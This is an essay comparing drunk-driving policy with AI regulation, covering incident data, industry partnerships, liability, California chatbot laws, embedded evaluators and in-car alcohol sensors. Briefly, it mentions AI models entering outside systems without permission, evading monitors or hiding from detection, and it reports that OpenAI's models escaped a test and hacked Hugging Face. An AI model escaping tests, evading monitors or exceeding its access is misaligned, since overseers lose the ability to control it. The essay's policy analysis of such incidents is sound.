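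Drunk-driving deaths fell again after 2005, to about 10,000 a year by 2010, but only partly because of progress against drunk driving. Traffic deaths of all kinds also fell by nearly a fifth, from about 43,000 in 2005 to about 35,000 in 2015, based on NHTSA's percentages. Drunk drivers' share of all traffic deaths was 29 percent in 2015, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2015 Data* (2016), and 30 percent in 2024.

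People who still drive drunk resemble the drunk drivers of the 1980s. In Dang's model, the odds that a driver in a fatal crash was drunk were about five times as high at night as by day, and nearly twice as high for men as for women. Most drunk-driving deaths now involve someone with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.15 or above. These drivers have lived through decades of advertisements, and many probably know the law well. More persuasion is unlikely to stop someone who has had ten drinks, so safety advocates have turned to more intensive enforcement and to devices that prevent a drunk person from driving.

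### What AI incident data could show

Researchers can debate an effect as small as 7 percent because the United States records every fatal crash and the definition of a road death hardly changes. Police can also measure drivers' alcohol levels, so researchers can compare drinking drivers with sober ones.

Data on present AI harms are much poorer than data on drunk driving. Coroners record suicides, but they don't routinely record whether the person had been confiding in a chatbot. The closest equivalent to a breath test would be the conversation logs, which the companies hold. Deaths after chatbot use could also rise simply because more people use chatbots, so a count of them would need a denominator, such as the number of teenagers who use chatbots heavily.

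New reporting rules, such as those in California's SB 53, will make the early figures especially misleading. If reports increase, it will most likely be because companies are disclosing incidents they previously did not report. A legislature that wants to evaluate a law should start collecting data before the law takes effect.

Comparing states could show whether child-safety rules work, as it did for the drinking age, but only if companies treat the states differently. A company that introduces parental alerts for California will often find it simpler to introduce them everywhere. That would protect more children but leave researchers without states to compare with California. Researchers could learn more from intermediate measures, such as how often a chatbot responds properly when a tester posing as a 14-year-old mentions self-harm. These responses can be observed more often than deaths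 and are closer to what the law regulates.

Counting catastrophes would be an almost useless way to judge whether a law reduced catastrophic AI risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year and a law halves it. The chance of going ten years without one would rise only from about 90 percent to about 95 percent, so a decade without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the law worked.

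Regulators could instead count lesser events, such as a model entering an outside system without permission or evading its monitors. This would be like testing drivers at the roadside before they crash. Roadside tests are informative because researchers know how steeply crash risk rises with BAC, and a reading of 0.10 meant the same in 2024 as in 1982. But nobody has established how the lesser AI incidents relate to a catastrophe, and the models change every few months. A fall in reported incidents might mean that developers had made their models safer, or that the models had become better at avoiding detection.

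## The alcohol industry as opponent, sponsor and partner

The alcohol industry fought the drinking age of 21, which research supports fairly well. Yet brewers also gave money to MADD, and distillers paid for campaigns against drunk driving. These positions are easier to reconcile given how each of the movement's demands would have affected sales.

### What each demand would have cost

The alcohol industry's position on a measure mostly depended on whether it would reduce sales. Punishing drunk drivers costs a brewer almost nothing, because the offender has already bought the beer. A drinking age of 21, by contrast, ends legal sales to everyone aged 18 to 20, including those who never drive.

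| Demand | Effect on sales | Industry response |
|---|---|---|
| Tougher penalties for repeat or very drunk offenders | Almost none | Support |
| Designated drivers | One person in a group abstains, on some nights | Support |
| Drinking age of 21 | No legal sales to people aged 18–20 | Opposition |
| Lower blood alcohol limits | Drivers order fewer drinks | Opposition |
| Sobriety checkpoints | Cautious customers drink less or stay at home | Opposition from restaurants |
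| Higher alcohol taxes | Every drink costs more | Opposition |

Designated drivers only partly fit the pattern, because they can cost a bar more sales than a lower legal limit would. Suppose four friends would each have had four drinks. If one stays sober to drive, the bar sells 12 drinks instead of 16. If the driver only stops one drink early to stay under a lower limit, the bar sells 15. But using a designated driver is voluntary, and many groups don't bother, while a legal limit applies to every driver on every night, including people who came alone.

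Drivers also can't tell what their blood alcohol level is, so many stop drinking well before they reach the limit. A lower limit could therefore reduce a restaurant's sales even to people who would never have reached 0.08. Its supporters were counting on this caution to save lives, which left little room for compromise.

### Brewers' money

Brewers were among MADD's early donors, and this divided the movement. Doris Aiken's group, RID, refused the industry's money. The case for accepting it was that a new organisation needed funds, and donations could pay for work with bereaved families. But donating made a brewer more respectable, and the brewer might expect MADD to leave its advertising alone.

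The donations did not stop MADD from campaigning for a drinking age of 21, which threatened brewers more than anything else on its agenda in 1984. MADD put much less pressure on alcohol advertising, but it had already chosen to blame the driver, so this doesn't show that the donations influenced it. MADD says it changed "Drivers" to "Driving" in its name in July 1984 to show that it opposed the action and not the person, but brewers could accept either name.

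Distillers also founded their own organisation in 1991, the Century Council (now Responsibility.org). It concentrated on underage drinking and on "hardcore" drunk drivers, meaning repeat offenders and those with very high blood alcohol readings. That emphasis fits the evidence on very drunk drivers, but it also does not target the industry's ordinary customers.

### The American Beverage Institute

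Restaurants had more to fear than distillers did, because most of their customers arrive by car. Richard Berman, who ran a public affairs firm in Washington, set up the American Beverage Institute (ABI) in 1991 to lobby for restaurants. In 1994, Lightner worked with the ABI to oppose lowering the blood alcohol limit to 0.08.

In 2000, the year Congress adopted the 0.08 penalty, ABI's John Doyle complained that the law was turning responsible social drinkers into outcasts. According to *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving*, Doyle said the job was to "defend drinking and driving". He exaggerated when he argued that people could hardly have a couple of drinks with dinner any more without risking a criminal charge. By federal planners' 1970 figures, a 180-pound man would need about six one-ounce whiskeys after a meal to reach 0.08. A smaller person would need fewer, but two glasses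 of wine with food would not bring most adults to that level.

ABI wanted police to replace checkpoints with roving patrols, which look for bad driving. Patrols catch the very drunk without worrying a diner who has had one glass, but checkpoints deter drunk driving by making people worry about being stopped. ABI also wanted to restrict ignition interlocks to repeat offenders and drivers with high blood alcohol readings. Interlocks for first offenders would cost restaurants very little business, so sales alone don't explain this position. ABI's managing director, Sarah Longwell, described the wider fear in a 2012 newspaper column, under a headline about a campaign "to end social drinking one law at a time".

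ABI campaigned hardest against Utah's move to a 0.05 limit, running an advertisement with the slogan "Utah: Come for Vacation, Leave on Probation". The limit took effect at the end of 2018. NHTSA later reported that Utah's fatal crash rate was about 20 percent lower in 2019 than in 2016, while the rate in the rest of the country fell by about 6 percent. One state's figures over so short a period can't settle whether a lower limit improves safety, but they don't support ABI's claim that it does little.

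### "Drink responsibly"

Alcohol companies have told customers to drink responsibly for decades. In *Defining strategies for promoting product through 'drink responsibly' messages*, Smith, Cukier and Jernigan (2014) studied alcohol advertisements in American magazines from 2008 to 2010. They found a responsibility message in 87 percent of the advertisements. None defined responsible drinking or named a situation in which people should not drink at all, so a reader could follow the message without changing how they drank.

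Moss, Albery and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of responsible drinking messages on attentional allocation and drinking behaviour*, measured how much students drank during a taste test in a simulated bar. Students drank more when there were responsible-drinking posters on the walls, perhaps simply because the posters reminded them of alcohol. The result is a reason to test such messages before using them, but a taste test differs too much from a night out with a car parked outside for the result to be an estimate of harm on the roads.

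*Evaluation of the Evidence Base for the Alcohol Industry's Actions to Reduce Drink Driving Globally* (Esser, Bao and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 266 industry initiatives against drunk driving and judged that fewer than 1 percent were consistent with evidence of what works. Many of the others had never been tested, so they may have had some effect. Only governments can carry out the most effective measures, such as lower legal alcohol limits and frequent breath testing. But brewers could have supported those measures, and in the United States they often fought them.

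The industry's vague messages have not been shown to work as well as paid campaigns backed by strict policing. They more clearly benefit the sponsor, because a company that already promotes responsibility can tell legislators that they don't need to act.

### "Decide to Ride" and a test for partnerships

In 2021 MADD joined Anheuser-Busch, the largest American brewer, and Uber in the campaign "Don't Drink and Drive, Decide to Ride". MADD calls the partnership the first of its kind, although brewers had supported its work in the 1980s. The drinks company Diageo later became one of the first members of the MADD Network, alongside Uber, the NFL and several insurers.

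The message served all three partners without asking anyone to drink less. Uber sells rides, Anheuser-Busch sells beer to people who don't have to drive home, and MADD gets advertising it could never afford on its own. The campaign may well have done some good, because a slogan about responsibility leaves drinkers to work out how to get home, and a ride solves that problem. But Anheuser-Busch had been running responsibility campaigns since the 1980s and would probably have run another without MADD.

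This suggests judging any partnership between campaigners and an industry by whether it secured something the company would not have done anyway. A concession that reduces the company's sales or gives outsiders power over it is good evidence of this, but a message that its marketing department could have written is not. Campaigners also have to consider what they gave up, which may include their readiness to criticise. MADD seems to have kept its independence here. In the same year, it helped persuade Congress to require new cars to have technology that prevents drunk driving, which would be worth far more than an advertising campaign if it worked as intended.

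### Suing the bar

The movement also had a way to put pressure on sellers without their agreement. A dram shop was a tavern that sold spirits by the dram, a small measure. Under *dram-shop liability*, someone whom a drunk customer injures can sue the bar that served the customer. The injured person usually has to establish three things:

1. The bar's staff served the customer alcohol.
2. The customer was under age, or was already visibly drunk.
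3. The drinking that followed led to the injury.

Courts traditionally rejected claims against alcohol sellers for crashes caused by their customers because they regarded the customer's decision to drink, not the sale, as the cause. Many states changed this by statute or court ruling, several in the 1980s.

*Effects of Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability on Traffic Crash Injuries* (Wagenaar and Holder, 1991) tracked Texas's single-vehicle injury crashes at night, which often involve alcohol. These crashes fell by 6.5 percent after a major suit against a seller was filed in 1983, and by another 5.3 percent after a second suit was filed in 1984. Because the falls began when the suits were filed, bars may have reacted to the threat of paying before any court made them pay. But Texas's oil industry was also slumping in those years, which may account for part of the fall.

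Later studies covered more states. *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives* (Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 11 of these studies. In the median study, liability was associated with 6.4 percent fewer alcohol-related traffic deaths. That is close to Dee's estimate for the 0.08 limit, and differences between states raise the same doubt about it.

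*Liability, Risk Perceptions, and Precautions at Bars*, a survey of bar owners and employees by Sloan, Liang and colleagues (2000), found that bars took more precautions where they faced a threat of civil suits. The evidence that criminal penalties and licensing rules had the same effect was weaker. One possible reason is that bar owners fear a lawsuit from an injured family more than an inspector who seldom visits.

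Liability also attracted lobbying. Some states capped the damages that families could win, and others, including Texas, protected bars whose employees had taken an approved training course. Such a defence encourages training, but it can also protect a bar whose trained bartenders keep serving drunk customers.

### Suing the chatbot maker

The families suing chatbot companies rely mainly on product liability, the law under which a manufacturer pays for injuries that a defective product causes. A company can argue that the user's own decision came between the product and the death, an objection that once defeated suits against bars. Legislators overcame it for alcohol by deciding that a seller should foresee what a drunk customer may do. They could likewise decide that a chatbot company should foresee what a 14-year-old who has mentioned suicide may do if the chatbot continues an intimate conversation.

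Dram-shop laws mainly protect other people from the customer. Many states don't let adults who drank too much sue over their own injuries, but the rules are often more permissive when the customer was a minor. Most of the chatbot suits concern harm to the user, so a bar that serves a minor is a closer comparison than one that serves a drunk adult.

Lawyers suing a chatbot company may also have a record of every word, if the family can obtain the logs, whereas lawyers suing a bar have to reconstruct an evening from receipts and witnesses' memories. The remedy could protect far more people than one bar's careful bartender does, because a company that changes how its chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager changes it for every user at once.

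Families who sue an AI company may recover little if it goes bankrupt, even while others go on using what it built. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after several families had sued it. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* links the filing partly to its legal problems. According to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, the company blamed high development costs. It owed more than $50 million and planned an auction starting with Disney's bid of $20 million, which would cover less than 40 percent of the debt. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) that Disney was also hiring much of the staff, and expects the technology to stay in use under licence.

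This problem is far worse for catastrophic risk. An AI system could cause harm worth many times everything its developer owns, but the developer can lose only what it owns. The threat of a lawsuit then deters much less than the harm would justify, and nobody can sue before the harm happens. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to combine a *duty of care*, an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, with safety tests and published results. It argues for this on child-safety grounds, but requiring tests before release matters even more where compensation afterwards would be impossible.

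### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

The right to sue was also central to the best-documented partnership between an AI company and safety campaigners. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents on technology, had co-sponsored a California bill to restrict children's use of chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Common Sense Media promised in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* to return with a stronger bill in 2026.

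Common Sense's founder, Jim Steyer, then proposed a ballot measure, which would have let voters bypass the governor. OpenAI responded with its own measure. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense's would have banned children from using some AI systems. If voters passed both, the one with more votes would win.

On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Under the terms announced by Common Sense Media (2026), companies would have to:

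- estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to those under 18;
- prevent chatbots from fostering emotional dependence or simulating romance with minors;
- give parents controls, and alert them to signs of self-harm;
- stop advertising aimed at children;
- submit to independent safety audits.

Common Sense's original measure would have let families sue, but the group gave that up. The state attorney general would enforce the new measure through financial penalties, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was frank that the company wanted an ally whom parents trusted. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*, he calls trust essential to the "societal license to be able to operate". Common Sense's Steyer wanted protections by whatever route was available.

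Other campaigners objected at once. In a February letter to legislators, published by Common Cause (2026), they warned that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing California consumer protections. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* sets out their main complaints: the measure focused on "severe harms", which left out much of the mental distress that companion chatbots can cause; legislators would need a two-thirds majority to change it if voters approved it; and Common Sense had negotiated without the groups it had been working with. John Bennett, who led one of those groups, thought Steyer had bargained in the wrong order, since campaigners usually start with an extreme ballot measure and use it to get a strong bill from the legislature.

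After Common Sense met its critics that month, the partners put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. But OpenAI still controlled the initiative and had $10 million in the campaign committee. In March, more than two dozen groups asked it to withdraw the measure completely, noting in their letter that at least seven families had sued OpenAI, according to EPIC (2026). Adam Billen of Encode AI, one of the groups, argues in Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns* that the paused measure was a threat, because if legislators passed something OpenAI disliked, it could pay to collect signatures and ask voters to override them. The groups also feared that the measure's rules on encrypted data would keep dead children's chat logs out of court.

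OpenAI was also the only funder of a coalition that lobbied for child-safety rules. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, citing the *San Francisco Standard*, reports that some people involved did not know this. A child-safety group can weigh a company's money against its own independence only if it knows where the money comes from.

### What the legislature passed

The legislature responded with SB 1119, the law named after Adam Raine. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all helped to shape it, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic argued successfully that the law shouldn't apply to it because it doesn't allow users under 18. On 28 August, the Friday before the final vote, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin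 Newsom* (2026) relays a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak to the governor that week, though it is unclear whether this influenced the change. OpenAI's letter telling Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill is dated the same Friday (OpenAI, 2026).

Even so, the law went further than the joint ballot measure in several ways.

| | Joint ballot measure, January 2026 | SB 1119, September 2026 |
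|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and families in some cases |
| Harm covered | Mainly physical injury, according to critics | Also harm to mental health, including from manipulative or flattering chatbots |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes |
| Changing it later | Two-thirds of the legislature | An ordinary bill |

The entry on families draws on the bill-tracking service GovBuddy (2026), which says that children and their parents may sue over harm caused by a violation.

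Judged by the test from the alcohol case, the partnership has a mixed record. In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a child-safety bill, which Newsom vetoed. Three months later the company publicly accepted audits and limits on emotional manipulation. That made it awkward for OpenAI to oppose them later, and its support may have helped Newsom sign a subsequent law. But OpenAI was facing lawsuits and a hostile ballot measure at the time, so it might have made concessions without a partner. The partnership's terms omitted the right to sue, which gives outsiders the most power over the company. The legislature, which was also hearing from the partnership's critics, restored that right.

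The partnership did not stop Common Sense from criticising OpenAI. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that in October 2026 Common Sense rated ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched that August, an "unacceptable risk". Its testers found that the product did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. OpenAI's promises had not made the product safe by Common Sense's standards.

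OpenAI's approach to catastrophic risk has shifted too. In spring 2026 it backed a state bill limiting developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. In August, after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Both positions would fit a company willing to accept more safety duties in return for less exposure in court, much as a bar might accept compulsory staff training as a defence against suits. A safety duty that OpenAI already meets would also require little change from it and might burden its rivals more.

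### Company money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their leaders also funded opposing sides in the elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposed state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded in 2025 to promote AI safeguards. The alcohol industry was never divided like this over whether to elect supporters of stricter regulation.

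In the 2026 midterms, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favouring safety did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). That doesn't show that the safety groups' money won seats, since a group can do well by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. It expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

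For legislators, the result probably matters most as evidence that heavy industry spending doesn't guarantee defeat for the industry's critics. For campaigners, Anthropic's money raises the question that divided MADD and RID, which was whether to accept funding from the industry they wanted regulated. Public First Action can afford to support safety laws partly because Anthropic funds it, and Anthropic has an interest in which laws the group supports. Campaigners could check whether the group also supports rules that Anthropic opposes.

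### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further than any brewer had by letting outside critics examine their work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it would give six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

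| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; others have less access | Four organisations, each with an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Evaluators publish independently |
| Company's powers | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

These agreements do better on the alcohol test than a joint advertising campaign because they give outsiders some power that the company can't easily take back. If METR finds something alarming, Anthropic can't stop it from saying so. An evaluator with this kind of access may also learn about models the public hasn't seen, which are the source of much of the concern about catastrophic risk.

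METR is at Anthropic by invitation and has no power to stop a release. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and the bank can't end the arrangement. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. Voluntary commitments in the AI industry also have a poor record. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the safety promises they made to the White House in 2023.

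A company has good reason to redact details that would help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but it could also redact the evidence that makes a warning convincing. Evaluators could reduce this danger by stating how much the company cut and whether the cuts changed their conclusions. The most persuasive sign that the agreements have secured something new would be if evaluators published a finding that a company plainly wanted to keep private, and the company then delayed a release or changed the model.

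## Building the safeguard into the car

Slogans, laws and licence suspensions all depend on people who have been drinking deciding not to drive, and drinkers are poor judges of their own fitness to drive. *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles* (Pirooz, Allen and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 30 percent of volunteers given alcohol in a laboratory said they felt safe to drive while over the legal limit. Safety advocates have therefore tried to take the decision away from the driver. They began with devices for convicted offenders, and in 2021 Congress ordered a version for every new car.

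### Interlocks for convicted drivers

The driver blows into an ignition interlock before starting the car, and a fuel cell inside measures the alcohol. If the reading is 0.02 or more, the car won't start. The driver must also give new samples at random moments during the journey, so one breath from a sober friend isn't enough.

According to *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*, engineers showed the first car with an alcohol interlock to the Department of Transportation in 1970. Offenders had strong reasons to cheat, and finding ways to prevent or expose tampering took years. The first national model standard did not come out until 1992. By about 2014, more than 300,000 offenders were using interlocks.

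State law decides which drivers must fit an interlock. In 2006, when MADD began campaigning on the issue, New Mexico was the only state that required one for every convicted drunk driver, including first offenders. By June 2015, 25 states did. Others require interlocks only for some offenders, the arrangement the American Beverage Institute prefers. California runs a pilot programme for specified offenders and has extended it to 2033, according to Carrier Management (2025).

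*In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts* (Walford, 2026) reports MADD's own figures, which include more than 336,000 blocked attempts in 2025. One person can fail the test several times in an evening, so this count overstates the number of drunken trips the devices prevented.

Comparisons between offenders are more informative. Research cited in *Integration of Body Sensor Networks and Vehicular Ad-hoc Networks for Traffic Safety* found that people with an interlock were 65 percent less likely to commit an alcohol-related traffic offence in the first year. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies and found a similar reduction of about two-thirds. After the devices came off, reoffending returned to roughly the level of offenders who had never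 had one. If the reduction had occurred because more careful offenders were more willing to fit an interlock, it should have lasted, so the device itself probably caused it, though without changing their habits.

*Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths in the United States* (Kaufman and Wiebe, 2016) found that laws requiring interlocks for all drunk-driving offenders were associated with 15 percent fewer alcohol-involved crash deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, calculated in *Alcohol-detection systems could prevent more than a fourth of U.S. road fatalities* (2020) that fitting interlocks for everyone convicted in the past five years would prevent at most 837 deaths a year, or about 8 percent of the drunk-driving toll at the time. Stopping convicted drivers from starting their cars while drunk therefore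 can't explain the whole 15 percent. Fear of having to fit an interlock may have deterred other drivers, but states with strict interlock laws may also have been doing more about drunk driving in general.

The figure of 837 is also why advocates wanted to go further. Most drivers in fatal drunk-driving crashes have no recent conviction, so a device fitted only to offenders' cars would not have stopped them.

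### Sensors for drivers who have done nothing wrong

Sober people won't put up with blowing into a tube before every trip. The alternative is *passive* detection, which requires nothing of the driver. In 2008 NHTSA and the car industry set up the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS) to develop it. NHTSA's partner is the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, a non-profit funded entirely by carmakers, including Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen, according to DADSS's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

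The breath sensor has to measure alcohol in air that has already mixed with the air in the car. It does this by shining infrared light through a sample and measuring how much the alcohol and the carbon dioxide each absorb. Air from deep in the lungs is about 5 percent carbon dioxide, or 50,000 parts per million, compared with about 400 in ordinary air. Dilution reduces the alcohol and the exhaled carbon dioxide by the same factor, so the sensor can correct for it:

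*alcohol in the lungs = alcohol measured × (50,000 ÷ carbon dioxide measured above the background level)*

If the sensor measures 1,400 parts per million of carbon dioxide where the background is 400, the breath is diluted fifty-fold, so the sensor multiplies the alcohol reading by 50.

Pirooz and colleagues compared the sensor with blood samples from 70 volunteers between 2015 and 2023. The correlation was 0.89, which is high but leaves about a fifth of the variation in blood alcohol unexplained. The sensor also read somewhat high. On the study's regression line, an uncorrected reading of 0.080 corresponded to a blood level of about 0.074, which is legal. The team adjusted for this afterwards.

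Two features of the test limit what it shows about everyday driving. All the versions tested required people to breathe towards the sensor, so the results don't cover passive detection. Only 73 of the 9,163 paired measurements came from people with no alcohol in their blood. Even if the sensor had produced no false alarms in those 73 measurements, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4 percent.

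The programme's other sensor shines a laser into the driver's skin where it touches a surface such as a button. It has measured alcohol in tissue in the laboratory, but funding delays led DADSS to suspend work on it in April 2025 to save money for the breath sensor.

The breath sensor's completion date has also slipped. In 2020 the programme expected some manufacturers to offer the sensor as an option by 2025. By late 2024 the programme expected to have a version ready to license at the end of 2025. It now plans to finish the passive version by the end of 2026 and license it from early 2027. NHTSA has estimated that fitting the sensor into a car model takes another 18 to 24 months, so buyers are unlikely to see it before the second half of 2028. MADD's *HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026) says carmakers received the breath design in 2025, but DADSS says commercial licences for the passive sensor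 are not yet available.

Cameras might be ready sooner. Many new cars already have one that detects distracted or sleepy drivers, and suppliers are extending the software to recognise signs of drinking in eye movements and steering. MADD lists several suppliers, including Smart Eye, whose system is due in two Japanese models in 2028. It says the upgrade could cost less than $10 a car, compared with $150 to $200 at first for the breath sensor. But these systems rely on behaviour, and a tired or ill driver may behave much like a drunk one. Signs in the steering also appear only once the car is moving, when stopping it is more dangerous.

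### What Congress ordered

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 told NHTSA to require drunk-driving prevention technology in all new passenger vehicles. Supporters call it the HALT Act, after the Abbas family of Michigan, whom a drunk driver killed in 2019. The technology must do at least one of two things, and then prevent or limit the car's operation:

- monitor the driver's performance passively and accurately identify whether the driver may be impaired;
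- passively and accurately detect a BAC of 0.08 or more.

NHTSA had until 15 November 2024 to issue a final rule. It could take up to three more years if a standard could not yet meet the general vehicle safety law, which requires every standard to be practicable and to have an objective test.

In January 2024 the agency published an advance notice, the step before a proposed rule. The notice, NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), asked the public whether to require alcohol detection, driver monitoring or both, and acknowledged that engineers had no agreed definition of "impairment". The deadline passed ten months later. That December, a report to Congress, NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), described a review of 331 technologies that found no product on the market able to identify a driver impaired by alcohol.

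The next report, NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (February 2026), said the findings had not materially changed and gave no date for a rule. The agency still had not proposed one in late October, according to Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026).

Opponents in Congress have failed to remove the requirement. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, introduced a repeal bill in February 2025 and later proposed an amendment to cut off money for the rule, which the House rejected 268 to 164 on 22 January 2026 (Hoodline, 2026). Dingell and Luján (2025), two of the law's backers in Congress, wrote to NHTSA's new administrator to press for faster action, but the agency has not sped up.

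NHTSA faces little penalty for missing a deadline under section 24220. The main consequence is that it must explain the delay to Congress every year, whereas states that ignored the drinking-age law lost highway money.

### How many sober drivers would it stop?

NHTSA's main objection is the number of mistakes such a system would make. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, or 620 million a day. The agency cites an estimate of 127 million drunken trips in 2020, which would be about one trip in 1,800. Sober trips are so much more common that even a small error rate would produce many false alarms.

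Suppose a device is equally accurate with drunk and sober drivers. The table shows how many sober trips the device would block, and what share of all blocked trips those would be.

| Accuracy | Sober trips blocked per day | Sober trips blocked per year | Sober share of all blocked trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.2 million | 2.3 billion | 95% |
| 99.9% | 620,000 | 227 million | 64% |
| 99.99% | 62,000 | 23 million | 15% |
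| 99.999% | 6,200 | 2.3 million | 2% |

At 99.9 percent accuracy, someone who makes 1,000 trips a year would be wrongly stopped about once a year, and nearly two out of three stops would be mistakes. NHTSA's report estimates "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year at that level, but its own trip figure implies more. Ann Carlson, who led the agency when it was preparing the 2024 notice, gave a higher estimate. According to Exponent, an engineering consultancy, she said that with nearly a billion trips a day, 99.9 percent accuracy could mean a million false positives. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes the mandate, considers even 99.99 percent unacceptable. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9 percent.

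This arithmetic overstates a breath sensor's mistakes because it treats all sober drivers alike. Most have no alcohol in their breath, and distinguishing 0.00 from 0.08 should be much easier than distinguishing 0.07 from 0.08. Many of the sensor's mistakes would affect people who had been drinking but were just under the limit. A camera's mistakes would be more likely to affect people who were exhausted or had an unusual way of moving their eyes.

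It would also help to let flagged drivers take a second test by breathing directly at the sensor. If the errors in the two tests were independent, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would fall to one in a million, or about 620 wrongly blocked trips a day. The errors would not be fully independent, because alcohol lingering in the mouth after a single sip could affect both tests. Regulators would also have to decide whether a system that sometimes requires drivers to breathe at it still counts as passive.

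Another option is to block only very drunk drivers. About two-thirds of drunk-driving deaths involve a driver at 0.15 or above, and a sensor set near that level would rarely stop anyone sober. But section 24220 ties alcohol detection to the 0.08 limit, so Congress might have to change the law to allow the easiest version to build.

### The estimate of 9,400 lives

When the House passed the law, MADD called section 24220 the most important legislation in its history and said it would prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year. The number comes from *Potential lives saved by in-vehicle alcohol detection systems* (Farmer, 2021). Farmer, who works for IIHS, used fatal crashes from 2015 to 2018 to estimate how many of the deaths would still have happened if no driver had had a BAC of 0.08 or above. At a BAC of 0.09, for example, a driver aged 35 or over is 16 times as likely to die in a crash as a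 sober one, which implies that about one in 16 of those deaths would have occurred even without alcohol. After subtracting the deaths that would have happened anyway, Farmer arrived at 37,636 preventable deaths over four years, or 9,409 a year.

That figure assumes that every car on the road has the system, that the sensor never misses a drunk driver, and that nobody disables it or borrows an older car. Because cars last a long time, Farmer calculated that even with an immediate mandate, it would take 12 years for the system to save 4,596 lives a year. MADD acknowledged the slow start when IIHS published the study. But MADD's 2026 fact sheet raises the original figure to more than 10,000 lives a year, credits it to IIHS, and doesn't mention the delay.

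Saving even half of the 9,409 lives would be a far larger gain than any plausible estimate for the 0.08 limit. But a system that is 99.9 percent accurate would wrongly block about 24,000 trips for each life saved, even if it saved all 9,409. Most of those blocked trips would mean a late arrival or a taxi fare, and many people would think the exchange worthwhile. A few would involve someone trying to reach a hospital or get away from a violent partner, and nobody has estimated how many deaths that would cause.

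### "Kill switches" and privacy

Section 24220 describes a system in which the car's own sensors detect impairment, and it doesn't call for a remote control. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* explain that social media posts are wrong to claim the government will be able to switch off any new car remotely from 2027. But the name "kill switch" has some basis, because the technology would stop a car against its driver's wishes.

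The serious version of the objection is about data. A car that detects that its owner has been drinking holds information that an insurer, an employer, the police or a spouse's divorce lawyer might want. The civil liberties groups ACLU, EFF and EPIC (2024) told NHTSA to limit how far the consequences of such a system reach, partly so that the public would accept it.

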